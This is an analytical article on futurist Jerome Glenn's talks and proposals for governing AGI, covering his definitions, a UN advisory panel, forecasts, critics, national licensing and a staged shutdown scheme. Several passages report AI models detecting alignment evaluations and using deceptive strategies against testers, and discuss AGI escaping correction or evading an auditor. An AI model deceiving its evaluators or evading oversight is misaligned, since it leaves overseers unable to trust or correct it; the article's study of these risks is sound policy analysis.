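# Jerome Glenn's interviews and talks on AGI risk and governance

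## Who is Jerome Glenn, and where has he spoken about AGI?

Jerome C. Glenn is an American futures researcher and the chief executive of the Millennium Project, a think tank in Washington, D.C. that studies long-range global problems. He has worked in the field for more than fifty years. Since about 2020, much of his public speaking has been about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle unfamiliar problems across many fields about as well as people or better. Glenn argues that governments must agree on rules for AGI before it arrives. He has made that argument on podcasts, at academic conferences, at a summit of parliamentarians and to a council of former presidents of the United Nations General Assembly.

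In an interview with Byron Reese, Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Jerome Glenn* (2019), Glenn traced the idea for the Millennium Project to 1988. The organisation dates from 1996 and has more than 70 "nodes" around the world, according to the show notes for London Futurists' *Governing the transition to AGI, with Jerome Glenn* (2022). A node is a group of people and institutions that looks for the best thinkers on a question in its own country. The project pools what the nodes find and publishes assessments, chiefly the *State of the Future* reports. Glenn told Reese that the project works "more like a public utility" than a consulting firm.

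Glenn's work on AGI also grew out of polling experts and sorting their answers. According to the host's notes for the podcast Artificial Intelligence and You, the European Commission hired him to write a paper on AGI, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, for Horizon, its research funding programme. He also submitted a paper with the same title to the United Nations. In it, he complained that governments had settled on values for the AI they already had but had paid little attention to the "initial conditions" of AGI, meaning the values, rules and guardrails that developers build in at the start. He expects those conditions to shape any more powerful AI that follows.

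The first part of Glenn's book *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in August 2025, presents the views of 55 experts and "thought leaders" on 22 questions. The Millennium Project's staff then drafted possible regulations and systems of global governance, which a panel from 47 countries rated. The 55 include Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates, but they may not all have answered Glenn's questions, because the project gathered their views both through interviews and from existing statements, according to its press release *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI*.

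### Narrow, general and super

Glenn divides AI into three kinds. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) is software with a limited purpose; his usual example is that AI that diagnoses cancer cannot drive a car. In the UN paper, AGI can solve new problems without being programmed for each one. It looks for the information it needs, learns from sensors, telephones people to interview them, and edits its own code to keep getting smarter, but humans still set its goals. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) sets its own goals and strategies, which humans don't understand and may not know about. In *Future of AGI*, his slides for a conference in Turku, Finland, Glenn (2025) called ANI a "tool" and AGI an "actor that can use tools".

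Narrow AI systems differ from AGI because they lack breadth and can't improve without human help, not because they are less skilled at a given task. The UN paper lists lip reading, protein folding and Go among the things they already do better or faster than people.

Glenn has two favourite comparisons. He likens narrow systems to the parts of the body that run without conscious thought, and says they will operate much of a city's infrastructure and leave people free for creative work. He also compares the development of AI to raising a child, with ANI as the child, AGI as the teenager and ASI as the adult. In *Work must begin today on forging international agreements*, Glenn (2026) wrote that parents control a young child, have some control over a teenager and none over an adult, and that parents who want a good adult have to pay attention to the passage into adolescence. He therefore emphasises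 the step from ANI to AGI, even though the step from AGI to ASI frightens him more.

Glenn makes the distinction at or near the start of most of his surviving slide decks. *Global Governance of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (Glenn, 2021), which he showed to government foresight officials at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), opens with the three forms. He does this because he thinks officials who hear a question about AGI answer it with policies made for ANI.

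He was already complaining about this in 2019, when he told Reese of a "tremendous confusion" between the three. After AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat a Go champion in Korea, many Koreans concluded that the machines Musk and Stephen Hawking had warned about were here, although AlphaGo could only play Go. In the UN paper, Glenn directed his complaint at institutions rather than the public. He wrote that standards bodies were making progress on ANI but had nothing for AGI, and that a meeting at the European Parliament in December 2022 had discussed "general purpose AI" but not AGI. The Turku slides open with two General Assembly resolutions on AI, one proposed by the United States and the other by China, and then present AGI as unfinished work.

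Glenn thinks the older policies will not be enough, and the UN paper uses auditing as an example. An auditor can inspect a fixed product once a year. If a system rewrites its own code, last year's audit is out of date, so Glenn wants continuous auditing.

The scheme has weaknesses, however. His own paper describes a "gray area" between ANI and AGI that includes Gato, a DeepMind network that performed 604 different tasks, and ChatGPT, which could already translate, write code and compose music. Such software has more than one purpose, and the "narrow" label has fitted the leading systems less well each year since. The EU's AI Act also now places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, so it is no longer quite true that officials have rules only for narrow tools. Glenn's Turku slides call for a second AI Act specifically for AGI.

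Glenn's boundary between AGI and ASI also shifts. If humans set an AGI's goals and an ASI sets its own, a system that develops its own objectives is an ASI. Yet the Turku slides quote a warning from an expert panel Glenn chaired that AGI might evolve "its own objectives" and seek power to carry them out. By 2026 he had split AGI into stages. Early AGI matches people across tasks, mid-AGI improves itself by rewriting its code, and later AGI passes into ASI. The middle stage was a main topic of his briefing in China that year, described in The Millennium Project's *Jerome Glenn Briefs UN Leaders and Tech Pioneers in China* (2026). The UN paper had included self-rewriting in its definition of AGI. Under the newer scheme a system can count as AGI without it, which matters when comparing his forecasts from different years.

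### The Council of Presidents and the AGI panel

The expert panel worked for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, whose members are former presidents of the Assembly. David Wood, a British futurist, dates the Council to 1992 and likens it to the House of Lords in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a post on his blog, dw2. Members of both bodies have long experience and less reason to please anyone, but the Council is less powerful. It has no part in the Assembly's votes, whereas the Lords can amend and delay bills.

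In 2009, supporters of the Council of Presidents sought observer status for it in the UN General Assembly. Their United Nations memorandum described the Council as working out how to serve as an advisory body to the sitting president. The Assembly's legal committee discussed the request, and some of the debate concerned observer status for non-governmental entities. On 14 December, Saudi Arabia withdrew the draft resolution on behalf of its sponsors, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* summary. The Council later lapsed and resumed work in October 2022. In April 2025 it met in Slovakia and adopted the text published as the United Nations' *Bratislava Declaration of the Council of Presidents* (2025). The Slovak mission had to write to the Secretary-General and ask him to circulate the text as an Assembly document.

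The Council convened the AGI panel, which published its report on 28 May 2025, as announced in The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). Its central request was an Assembly session devoted to AGI. The nine members appear with their countries in a slide deck by Glenn, in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*:

- Jerome Glenn (United States), chair
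- Renan Araujo (Brazil)
- Yoshua Bengio (Canada), a pioneer of deep learning
- Joon Ho Kwak (South Korea)
- Stuart Russell (United States and United Kingdom), co-author of a standard AI textbook
- Jaan Tallinn (Estonia), a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk
- Mariana Todorova (Bulgaria), who also chairs the Millennium Project's Bulgarian node
- José Villalobos (Costa Rica)
- Lan Xue (China), a scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University

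Bengio and Russell give the panel scientific weight, and Xue's presence makes it hard to mistake the report for an American or European position. But Bengio, Russell and Tallinn had all signed the 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, so the panel was not a cross-section of opinion.

Glenn's titles can make his access to the UN sound more formal than it is. A briefing to the Council reaches perhaps a dozen people who know the Assembly well and can get a hearing from its current president, while a briefing to the General Assembly would reach the delegations of 193 states, which can propose resolutions and vote on them. Glenn distinguishes between the two in his own accounts. After the Council met in New York, he wrote in his *Mini Trip Report* (2025) of 8 October about "arrangements" to brief UN members on the panel's findings. He also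 wrote that Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's new president, had joined the Council for dinner and talked about AGI. In December he updated the Council again in Riyadh. He wrote in a second *Mini Trip Report* (2025) that the declaration from that meeting would call for a briefing of Assembly members, so that briefing had not yet taken place. The following May, he spoke to the Council again in China.

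### What survives of the talks

The records of Glenn's statements vary widely in quality. The best are in his own words. The 2019 Voices in AI transcript is only an excerpt, but it preserves his phrasing and hesitations. In it, he raised the question of how long the step from general to super AI would take, and said that nobody knew and that it might never happen. The next best records are slide decks from the OECD, Turku, a briefing published by The Millennium Project (2026), and the Montevideo summit, where Glenn addressed parliamentarians (*Anticipatory Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, 2023). The slides show the claims he presented but not what he said about them aloud, and many contain other people's sentences.

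Podcast notes are much less detailed. Emerj (2020) lists three topics for its interview, including "win-win scenarios for international collaboration", but does not describe the scenarios. The London Futurists notes are fuller but harder to use, because they list topics without identifying who held which view. One point, that most political advisers understand AGI poorly and push the discussion back to ANI, sounds like Glenn and agrees with his UN paper. Another, that controlling AGI is "likely to be impossible" while controlling the companies is more credible, could be Glenn's opinion or a host's.

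For several of Glenn's interviews, the only written record is a summary by the Millennium Project, and the recording is the only fuller source. *AI and You podcast with Jerome Glenn* (Di Berardo, 2024) outlines both halves of his conversation with Peter Scott, though Scott's own notes also refer listeners to a transcript on the HumanCusp blog. The Millennium Project's *Seeking Delphi™ on AI implications and regulation* (2024) is a short notice of a podcast with Mark Sackler, and its *Deep Interview with Jerome Glenn by SingularityNET* (2024) is a short notice of a video for an AI company. The Millennium Project's *Global AGI governance and the synthetic society* (2026) is a more substantial summary of his talk with the anthropologist Thomas Reuter and attributes particular arguments to Glenn.

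Announcements establish even less. The Millennium Project's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025) named Glenn as a speaker in Istanbul. Mindplex's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025), a review by someone who watched online, confirms that the event took place and that recordings exist. Di Berardo's *AI/AGI Diplomacy and Great Power Rivalry* (2026), a notice from two days before the Bangkok event, is evidence of the invitation and the programme, but not of what Glenn said there.

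| Date | Appearance | Audience | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Voices in AI | Podcast listeners | Transcript excerpt from Voices in AI |
| 22 August 2020 | AI Futures | Business podcast listeners | Topic list from Emerj |
| 11–13 October 2021 | OECD foresight meeting | Government foresight staff | Slides by Glenn |
| 21 December 2022 | London Futurists | Podcast listeners | Audio; show notes from London Futurists |
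| 26 September 2023 | Parliamentary summit, Montevideo | Over 300 people from 70 parliaments | Slides by Glenn; 23-minute video |
| 8 and 15 April 2024 | AI and You, two parts | Podcast listeners | Audio; notes from Artificial Intelligence and You |
| April 2024 | Seeking Delphi | Podcast listeners | Audio; notice from the Millennium Project |
| 17 July 2024 | SingularityNET | Online viewers | Video; notice from the Millennium Project |
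| 12 June 2025 | Futures conference, Turku | 330 participants | Slides by Glenn |
| 20–26 September 2025 | Meetings in New York | Council of Presidents; two conferences | Trip report by Glenn |
| 21–23 October 2025 | Beneficial AGI Summit, Istanbul | AI researchers and policymakers | Announcement from the Millennium Project; event recordings |
| December 2025 | Council meeting, Riyadh | Nine former Assembly presidents | Trip report by Glenn |
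| May 2026 | Shanghai and Hangzhou | Council of Presidents; an education conference | Slides and report from the Millennium Project |
| 7 July 2026 | Extra InfoHub | Online viewers | Video; summary from the Millennium Project |
| 4 December 2026 (announced) | Global Future Forum, Bangkok | Forum participants | Advance notice by Di Berardo |

Glenn's trip reports need the most care because he writes them himself and sends them to friends and supporters, but their basic facts agree well with other records. The Millennium Project's *Mini Trip Report* (2023) lists delegations from more than 50 countries at Montevideo, a lower figure than the 70 parliaments in the organisers' outcome document, the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Second World Summit of the Committees of the Future 2023* (2023). The Inter-Parliamentary Union programme independently lists Glenn among the main speakers. For Turku, he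 reported 330 people from 40 countries, and the Millennium Project later counted 39 countries.

Glenn gives little evidence of how his talks affected audiences. The New York report begins with "substantial increases in the awareness of AGI issues" but offers no measure of awareness. In his June *Mini Trip Report* (2025) on Finland and Britain, Glenn described asking a London seminar to take the panel's report to the foreign minister and members of Parliament. A participant called for a show of hands from those who would really do it, and most hands went up. This is good evidence that the audience was sympathetic, but Glenn does not report whether anyone followed through.

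## What does he say could go wrong, and how soon?

In *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, a 2025 essay for the journal *Horizons*, Glenn argues that the danger comes from a race in which companies and governments put speed ahead of safety. Good intentions don't help, because a company that believes it is more responsible than its rivals feels a moral duty to reach AGI first. Its rivals believe the same about themselves, so they all speed up and may all cut corners. Glenn thinks military programmes work the same way.

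A laboratory trying to beat its rivals has reasons to cut corners, which leads to poor initial conditions for AGI. In his 2023 Montevideo slides, Glenn listed some good initial conditions. An AGI should be unable to disable its own off switch and should copy itself only under human supervision. People should be able to check why it is doing something, and developers should test its values in very large simulations.

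In the next step, the AGI rewrites its own code, becomes more capable and rewrites the code again, faster than people could. Eventually it becomes an ASI that nobody can correct. In the *Horizons* essay, Glenn called loss of control "inevitable" without national and international regulation. In January 2026, he reworked the essay for a study of human resilience and wrote only that it was "possible" (Glenn, 2026). The weaker claim is easier to defend because any of these steps might not happen.

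The essay also describes another route to ASI, in which many AGIs from many governments and companies could rewrite their own code, interact, and "give birth to many new forms" of superintelligence. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, his slides for the Council of Presidents in May 2026, Glenn (2026) attributed a bolder version to unnamed others, who believe ASI will become a sentient species that emerges from the interactions of millions of AGI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks on their own.

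The idea that ASI could emerge from the interactions of millions of agents fits badly with Glenn's comparison between AI and a growing child. In that case, one well-built AGI wouldn't guarantee a good ASI, because it would be only one participant and others may be badly built. That strengthens the case for rules that cover every country, but weakens the hope that careful initial conditions will shape the ASI. The topics in London Futurists' *Governing the transition to AGI* include whether an ASI could defy its initial conditions altogether. Glenn claims only that a well-managed passage to AGI is "likely" to shape what comes after.

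### The six dangers, and the hopes

Glenn's May briefing lists six dangers from the AGI panel's 2025 report. The first is irreversible loss of oversight, which could happen as developers connect self-improving systems to one another and to infrastructure. The fifth, existential risk, goes further because AGI might try to overpower people or help someone cause mass harm. As evidence for this risk, Glenn cites behaviour that researchers have already seen in tests. He wrote that Claude 3.7 often detected when it was in an alignment evaluation, and he named five other models with documented deceptive strategies, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. These results are good evidence that AI systems can deceive their testers, but much weaker evidence that an AGI would seek power.

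Weapons of mass destruction and attacks on infrastructure are mainly dangers of misuse. AGI could help states or terrorists build chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the panel thought that large swarms of AGI-controlled weapons might count as a new category of weapon of mass destruction. AGI could also launch or assist cyberattacks on energy grids, banks, transport and hospitals. Neither danger depends on self-improvement or ASI, so both would remain even if the rest of Glenn's causal chain were wrong.

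The fourth danger is concentration of power. A few states or companies that kept AGI to themselves could gain monopolies over "intelligence, innovation, and industrial production", and rivals might go to war over it. The panel also expected mass unemployment and AI-generated propaganda that undermines democracy. Glenn himself thinks technological unemployment will be different this time because the internet spreads a new technology everywhere at once, people have few pauses in which to adjust, and machines can learn how a person does a job and then do it better.

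The last item, the loss of AGI's benefits, would result from failing to manage the other five. Glenn thinks well-managed AGI could cure cancer, regenerate cells, fit teaching to each pupil, help end poverty and address climate change. Elsewhere in the essay he adds longer lives and a more peaceful world. In *Video-interview with Jerome Glenn on AGI, Futurists, and Global Governance* (Di Berardo, 2025), he says AGI could be the most powerful tool people have ever created "or the most dangerous". He therefore wants rules in place when AGI arrives, and a permanent ban would bring about one of his six dangers. He doesn't estimate how likely the benefits are, and they are as speculative as the harms.

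In an earlier talk in Montevideo, Glenn warned that AGI would make the combination of organised crime, terrorism, information warfare and corruption so powerful that democracy and free markets would become "an illusion". In the panel's list, organised crime is only one of several groups that might attack infrastructure. The London Futurists notes, also from an earlier talk, describe a risk of catastrophic social destabilisation if "the mother of all panics" about AGI breaks out on top of existing culture wars, though the phrase may be a host's. Such a panic could do harm even if AGI never arrived, because it needs only a widespread belief that AGI is coming.

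### Why start before anyone knows the date?

Glenn told the parliamentarians in Montevideo that some experts thought AGI was possible in as little as three to five years. He argued that countries would probably need about as long to negotiate agreements, design an international system and begin to put it into practice, so it was wise to start exploring the options immediately, despite the objection that early rules would stifle development.

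The argument for starting early doesn't depend on a firm date for AGI. If the agreements take four years, governments that started in September 2023 would have rules by September 2027, and those that waited two years would have them by September 2029. The delay matters most if AGI arrives between those dates, when only the governments that started early would have rules in place. An early start is worthwhile if the chance of AGI arriving in that gap, multiplied by the harm the rules would prevent, outweighs the resources needed to start early. Exploration takes few resources, so even a modest chance is enough.

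A detailed treaty is harder to justify this way. People who don't know when AGI will arrive usually don't know what it will look like either, and they may write rules for the wrong technology. The four years are also a guess. Glenn points out that governments have known about global warming for decades and still have no international system to turn it around. If AGI rules took that long, a two-year head start would make little difference for AGI that arrived in 2028, unless a partial agreement could help in the meantime.

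### How his dates have moved

Glenn usually takes his dates from other people. In the *Horizons* essay, he cited "many AGI experts" and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who described a "San Francisco Consensus" that AGI would take three to five years. The table converts Glenn's main statements into calendar dates.

| When he spoke or wrote | What he was dating | Time given | Calendar date |
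|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AGI, including self-rewriting code | 3–5 years at the earliest | 2026–2028 |
| 2025 | AGI | Possible within 5 years | By 2030 |
| November 2025 | Institutions to govern AGI | 3 years | By November 2028 |
| May 2026 | Mid AGI | 2–5 years | 2028–2031 |
| July 2026 | Signs of emerging ASI | Already visible | 2026 |

Glenn's 2023 and 2026 forecasts are not directly comparable, because he changed how he defined AGI. In Montevideo in 2023, he included self-rewriting code in AGI. By May 2026, he included it only in mid AGI, and "some say" developers had already reached early AGI. His 2023 forecast for AGI is therefore best compared with his 2026 forecast for mid AGI. The first gave a window of 2026–2028, which was three to five years away. The second, 32 months later, gave a window of 2028–2031, which was two to five years away.

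In 2023 Glenn reported what some experts thought possible, and an arrival in 2028 would fit both windows, so the prediction hasn't failed. But a listener who heard only "AGI in three to five years" in 2023 and "some say we have achieved AGI" in 2026 would think the forecast had come true, even though Glenn estimated that the self-improving system he worried about was still at least two years away.

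Glenn's target for governments is tight even on the later dates for AGI. In November 2025, he asked an audience to press for national licensing and a UN General Assembly session leading to an international AGI agency. "We should get all this done in three years", he wrote. That means November 2028, six months into the window for mid AGI in his May 2026 forecast, which runs from May 2028 to May 2031.

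Glenn argued in a July 2026 interview that there were already signs of emerging ASI, according to *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (Di Berardo, 2026). Two months earlier, he had said ASI would come after mid AGI, which he didn't expect before 2028. Di Berardo's summary doesn't name the signs. The statements are compatible if the signs are early warnings, such as deception or agents that coordinate in unexpected ways. They conflict if he meant that ASI itself had begun to appear, unless he thinks interacting agents can skip mid AGI.

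### Do half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction?

In both the essay and the May briefing, Glenn cited a survey by the "Center for Human Technology". He wrote that half of the AI researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance that humanity would die out because it failed to control AI. He seems to mean the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, which ran no such survey. The notes to its recorded talk *The AI Dilemma* (2023) contain a sentence almost identical to Glenn's.

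The figure almost certainly comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded. It asked some of them how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that only 162 people answered that question, so "half of AI researchers" originally meant a little over 80 people.

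The result held up when Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those they contacted. The median among the 661 who answered the question about control was again 10%. Two other groups were asked about AI causing the same outcomes, with no mention of control, and their medians were 5%. Glenn's statistic comes from the question about control, the wording that produces the highest number. The gap is odd because failure to control AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be noise, or that a specific story might seem more believable. Noise is now a less likely explanation, because the gap reappeared with four times as many respondents.

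Critics also doubt that the respondents represent the field. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out the leading venues for AI ethics. She also speculated that junior people and those keen to be heard were more likely to reply. In the journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported that most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that everyone who completed the survey also answered another question about "extremely bad" outcomes, which provides a check on the extinction answers.

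Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found little worry about an existential threat. The two findings can both be true, because a researcher may think extinction has a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about disinformation, which 86% of those asked in 2023 thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

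Glenn could easily correct his slide, and the claim would still be alarming. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, about half of the researchers who answered one question gave at least a 10% chance that failure to control AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. On his slide, Glenn gives the wrong source and leaves out disempowerment, which people could survive.

### What the evidence of late 2026 suggests

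The same researchers' forecasts for advanced AI now look less reliable. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and they expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Less than three years later, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. According to the company, an internal model generated the proof, and its GPT-6 Astra model formalised and verified it. The disclosure appears in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review of whether AGI has arrived.

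NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that AGI had been achieved. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there". The AGI Society pointed out that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. It then compared Astra with tests researchers had proposed. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning between requests. The benchmark's makers warn that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Still, Glenn's early AGI is now a reasonable description of the best systems, though people will disagree about how many cognitive tasks count.

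Mid AGI is the more important stage for his argument. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, judged by how long the task takes human testers. METR's original results showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A year at that rate multiplies a horizon by eight. For METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found some abilities still improving exponentially. But models were weaker at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A system that improves itself without people would need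 to be good at that kind of task.

METR also found that AI was already speeding up its own development. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. This is some way short of mid AGI, since Anthropic still relies on human researchers, but it is an earlier stage of the same feedback loop. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

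That estimate changed other forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, something close to mid AGI will arrive before Glenn's window opens, and institutions that are not ready until November 2028 will be too late.

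These forecasts change quickly, though. Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). METR's report on Anthropic was also the biggest reason for the November change, so the two are not independent evidence.

Even if AI soon automates AI research, superintelligence may not follow. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he became much more confident in the first step, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could slow progress even with unlimited AI labour. He argued that a doubling of speed without such a shortage rules out the strongest versions of this objection, but that the shortage could still come later. In his scheme,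 Glenn moves from mid AGI to later AGI without addressing this possibility.

### Is AGI the wrong thing to worry about?

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender reject the idea of AGI, arguing that the term is vague and refers to no particular imminent technology. Its definitions vary with the interests of the people who use it. For example, a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender think the promise of AGI helps executives attract money and avoid accountability, and that warnings that AGI will kill everyone encourage the same belief in an all-powerful machine. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender also criticizes the older term "artificial intelligence", which she says has never referred to a coherent set of technologies.

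Glenn's shifting definitions give this criticism some force. But he could drop the word "AGI" and keep most of his argument, because governments can write rules for any system that rewrites its own code or deceives its testers. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words, which is a poor guide to what systems such as Astra can now do. Their political point is harder to answer, because politicians who are preparing for superintelligence have less time for the harms that AI causes now. Many members of the UN's scientific panel on AI also give priority to those harms. Glenn can at least reply that he uses AGI to argue for regulation, unlike Hanna and Bender's main targets, who use it to argue against regulation.

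In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept much of what Hanna and Bender deny. They think advanced AI will keep improving quickly and will transform society, but that the speed of the transformation will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They take self-improvement seriously but see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

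Glenn agrees that institutions are slow, and wants governments to start early because agreements take years. He could also reply that bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI more than its harms. A cyberattack on a power grid doesn't need the trials and approval that a new drug does. But attackers face obstacles too, and Kapoor and colleagues want society to add more of them. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence. Unlike an AGI treaty, stronger power grids and hospitals would be useful even if AGI never arrived. They would do much less against an ASI that nobody could correct. How much that matters depends on whether AI can learn to do open-ended research without people. On that question, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is more worrying than its tests of judgement.

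## What does he ask governments and the UN to do, and what has come of it?

Glenn wants governments to regulate the companies and laboratories that develop AGI, because it may be too late to regulate a system once it can rewrite its own code. In 2022 he and his London Futurists hosts discussed three ways of living with such a system, which are listed in the London Futurists notes as "Hope", "Control" and "Merge" but not defined. The names suggest trusting the system to be benign, keeping it under human command, and joining human minds to it. According to the notes, all three have problems, and good initial conditions could make a huge difference to each. Developers choose those conditions, so they are the obvious people to regulate.

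Glenn's proposals also fit the view in those notes, whether his or a host's, that controlling the companies is more credible than controlling AGI. A company has offices, a bank account and an electricity bill, and a court can fine it. The speakers compared AGI with cars and with nuclear materials. Governments license millions of drivers and accept that some will crash, but they try to account for every kilogram of plutonium because one theft could be a disaster. AGI might be as common as cars and as dangerous as plutonium, so neither approach would suit it.

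### Licences at home, a treaty abroad

Glenn proposes that each country require a licence to develop or use AGI, and that a UN convention set common rules for a UN agency to enforce. In his 2023 slides for Montevideo, he told parliamentarians that they would have to create the national licensing systems and ratify the convention, and should coordinate the two. By May 2026, he was suggesting that the Inter-Parliamentary Union form a committee with AGI experts to write model licensing legislation for any country to use.

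National licensing and a UN convention would support each other. A developer that failed to get a licence in one country could move to another, unless a convention held both countries to similar rules. But licensing could start without the UN. The government of a large market could require a licence from anyone selling AGI there, and foreign developers would have to comply or lose those customers. This requirement wouldn't affect a secret military programme or a model that people had already downloaded.

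The Montevideo slides suggest what a licence might require. Besides the off switch and supervised copying, Glenn wanted an AGI to distinguish how people behave from how they should behave. He also wanted developers to be able to find out why an AGI caused harm, unexpected behaviour to trigger an evaluation, and AI-generated content to carry a watermark showing its source. He proposed building on the values that international bodies had already agreed for narrow AI, and on Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. An inspector could check for a watermark fairly easily. It would be much harder to check whether an AGI can distinguish how people behave from how they should, because people disagree about how they should behave. Asimov's laws also seem a poor model for a regulator, since many of his stories are about how they go wrong.

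He wrote in *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance* (Glenn, 2026) that the licensing systems and the UN agency must both be in place before anyone releases AGI on the internet. That deadline may already have passed for early AGI, which "some say" developers have reached, so it makes more sense for mid AGI.

### Who switches it off, and when?

In Montevideo, Glenn gave an example of how companies, users, governments and the UN could share responsibility for shutting down a dangerous AGI. A built-in system would audit the AGI continuously and switch it off if necessary. If that failed, the user would receive a warning to shut it down. If the AGI was still running, an instant message would go to the national regulator and, as a last resort, to the UN agency. He said all four parties would still have to work out the details.

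The audit can work only if the AGI can't alter or deceive the auditor. That would be hard to ensure with a system that rewrites its own code, and Glenn cites models that mislead their testers. The auditing software would probably have to run on separate machines that the AGI couldn't access.

The user needs a working off switch and a reason to use it. Someone who rents access to a model can close their own session, but the model keeps running for everyone else. A hospital might hesitate to turn off a system its patients depend on, and a criminal would ignore the warning.

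The national regulator needs staff on duty day and night, the legal power to act immediately, and a way to reach the computers, which may be in another country. Governments can already do some of this. At a United Nations press briefing on 1 July 2026, an Al Jazeera reporter said the US government had withdrawn two AI models, Mythos and Fable 5, and restored access the night before. But making a company suspend a product is easier than stopping an AI system that resists.

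The UN agency would need a power that no UN body has over a company. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, can report a state to the Security Council but can't close a reactor. An AGI agency would probably have to appeal to the same government whose regulator had just failed. International pressure might help if the regulator was slow or short of expertise. It would help much less if the government wanted the system to keep running, especially if it could veto Security Council action, as the United States and China can.

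The order of the steps also wastes time, because each party hears of the problem only after the previous one has failed. A system that copies itself could be running elsewhere before the UN is warned. Warning everyone at once would be faster, but all four parties would still depend on the same off switch.

In his May 2026 slides, Glenn added a test for when to shut a system down, which he credited to the chief executive of Microsoft AI. It has four conditions, and a system must meet all of them without human involvement:

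- It can improve itself repeatedly by rewriting its own code.
- It can set its own goals.
- It can acquire resources.
- It can act autonomously.

Waiting for all four conditions could be dangerous. In Glenn's usual scheme, a system that sets its own goals is already an ASI, which people can't control. They would therefore be trying to switch it off at about the point where he expects the switch to stop working. It would be safer to act when a system met two or three of the conditions, or when tests showed that it was close to meeting all four.

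Regulators would also need to make the conditions measurable. If a program rents extra computing power with its owner's credit card, it has acquired resources in some sense, but few people would want to shut it down for that. Someone would have to set the thresholds and test the systems before release, and the slide doesn't assign that job to anyone.

### Seven ways to govern AGI

For the international level, Glenn presented seven possible models in Montevideo and named a weakness in each.

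| Model | How it would work | Weakness Glenn named |
|---|---|---|
| A body like the IAEA or the World Trade Organization | A central agency with enforcement powers | Probably too static for AGI |
| A body like the UN's climate science panel, alongside treaties | Scientists assess the evidence and states agree the rules | Has not led to a system for governing climate change |
| International Science and Technology Organization | An online network pools knowledge in real time and governs through information | No proof that information is powerful enough |
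| Global Governance Coordinating Committees | Countries apply sanctions and court rulings, and insurers adjust premiums | Too many ways for developers to avoid the standards |
| International technical standards | Auditors and licensing bodies apply them, which affects what people buy | Needs every country to ratify |
| Existing bodies for telecoms, trade and intellectual property | Each governs a part of AGI | Not enough to cover every AGI system |
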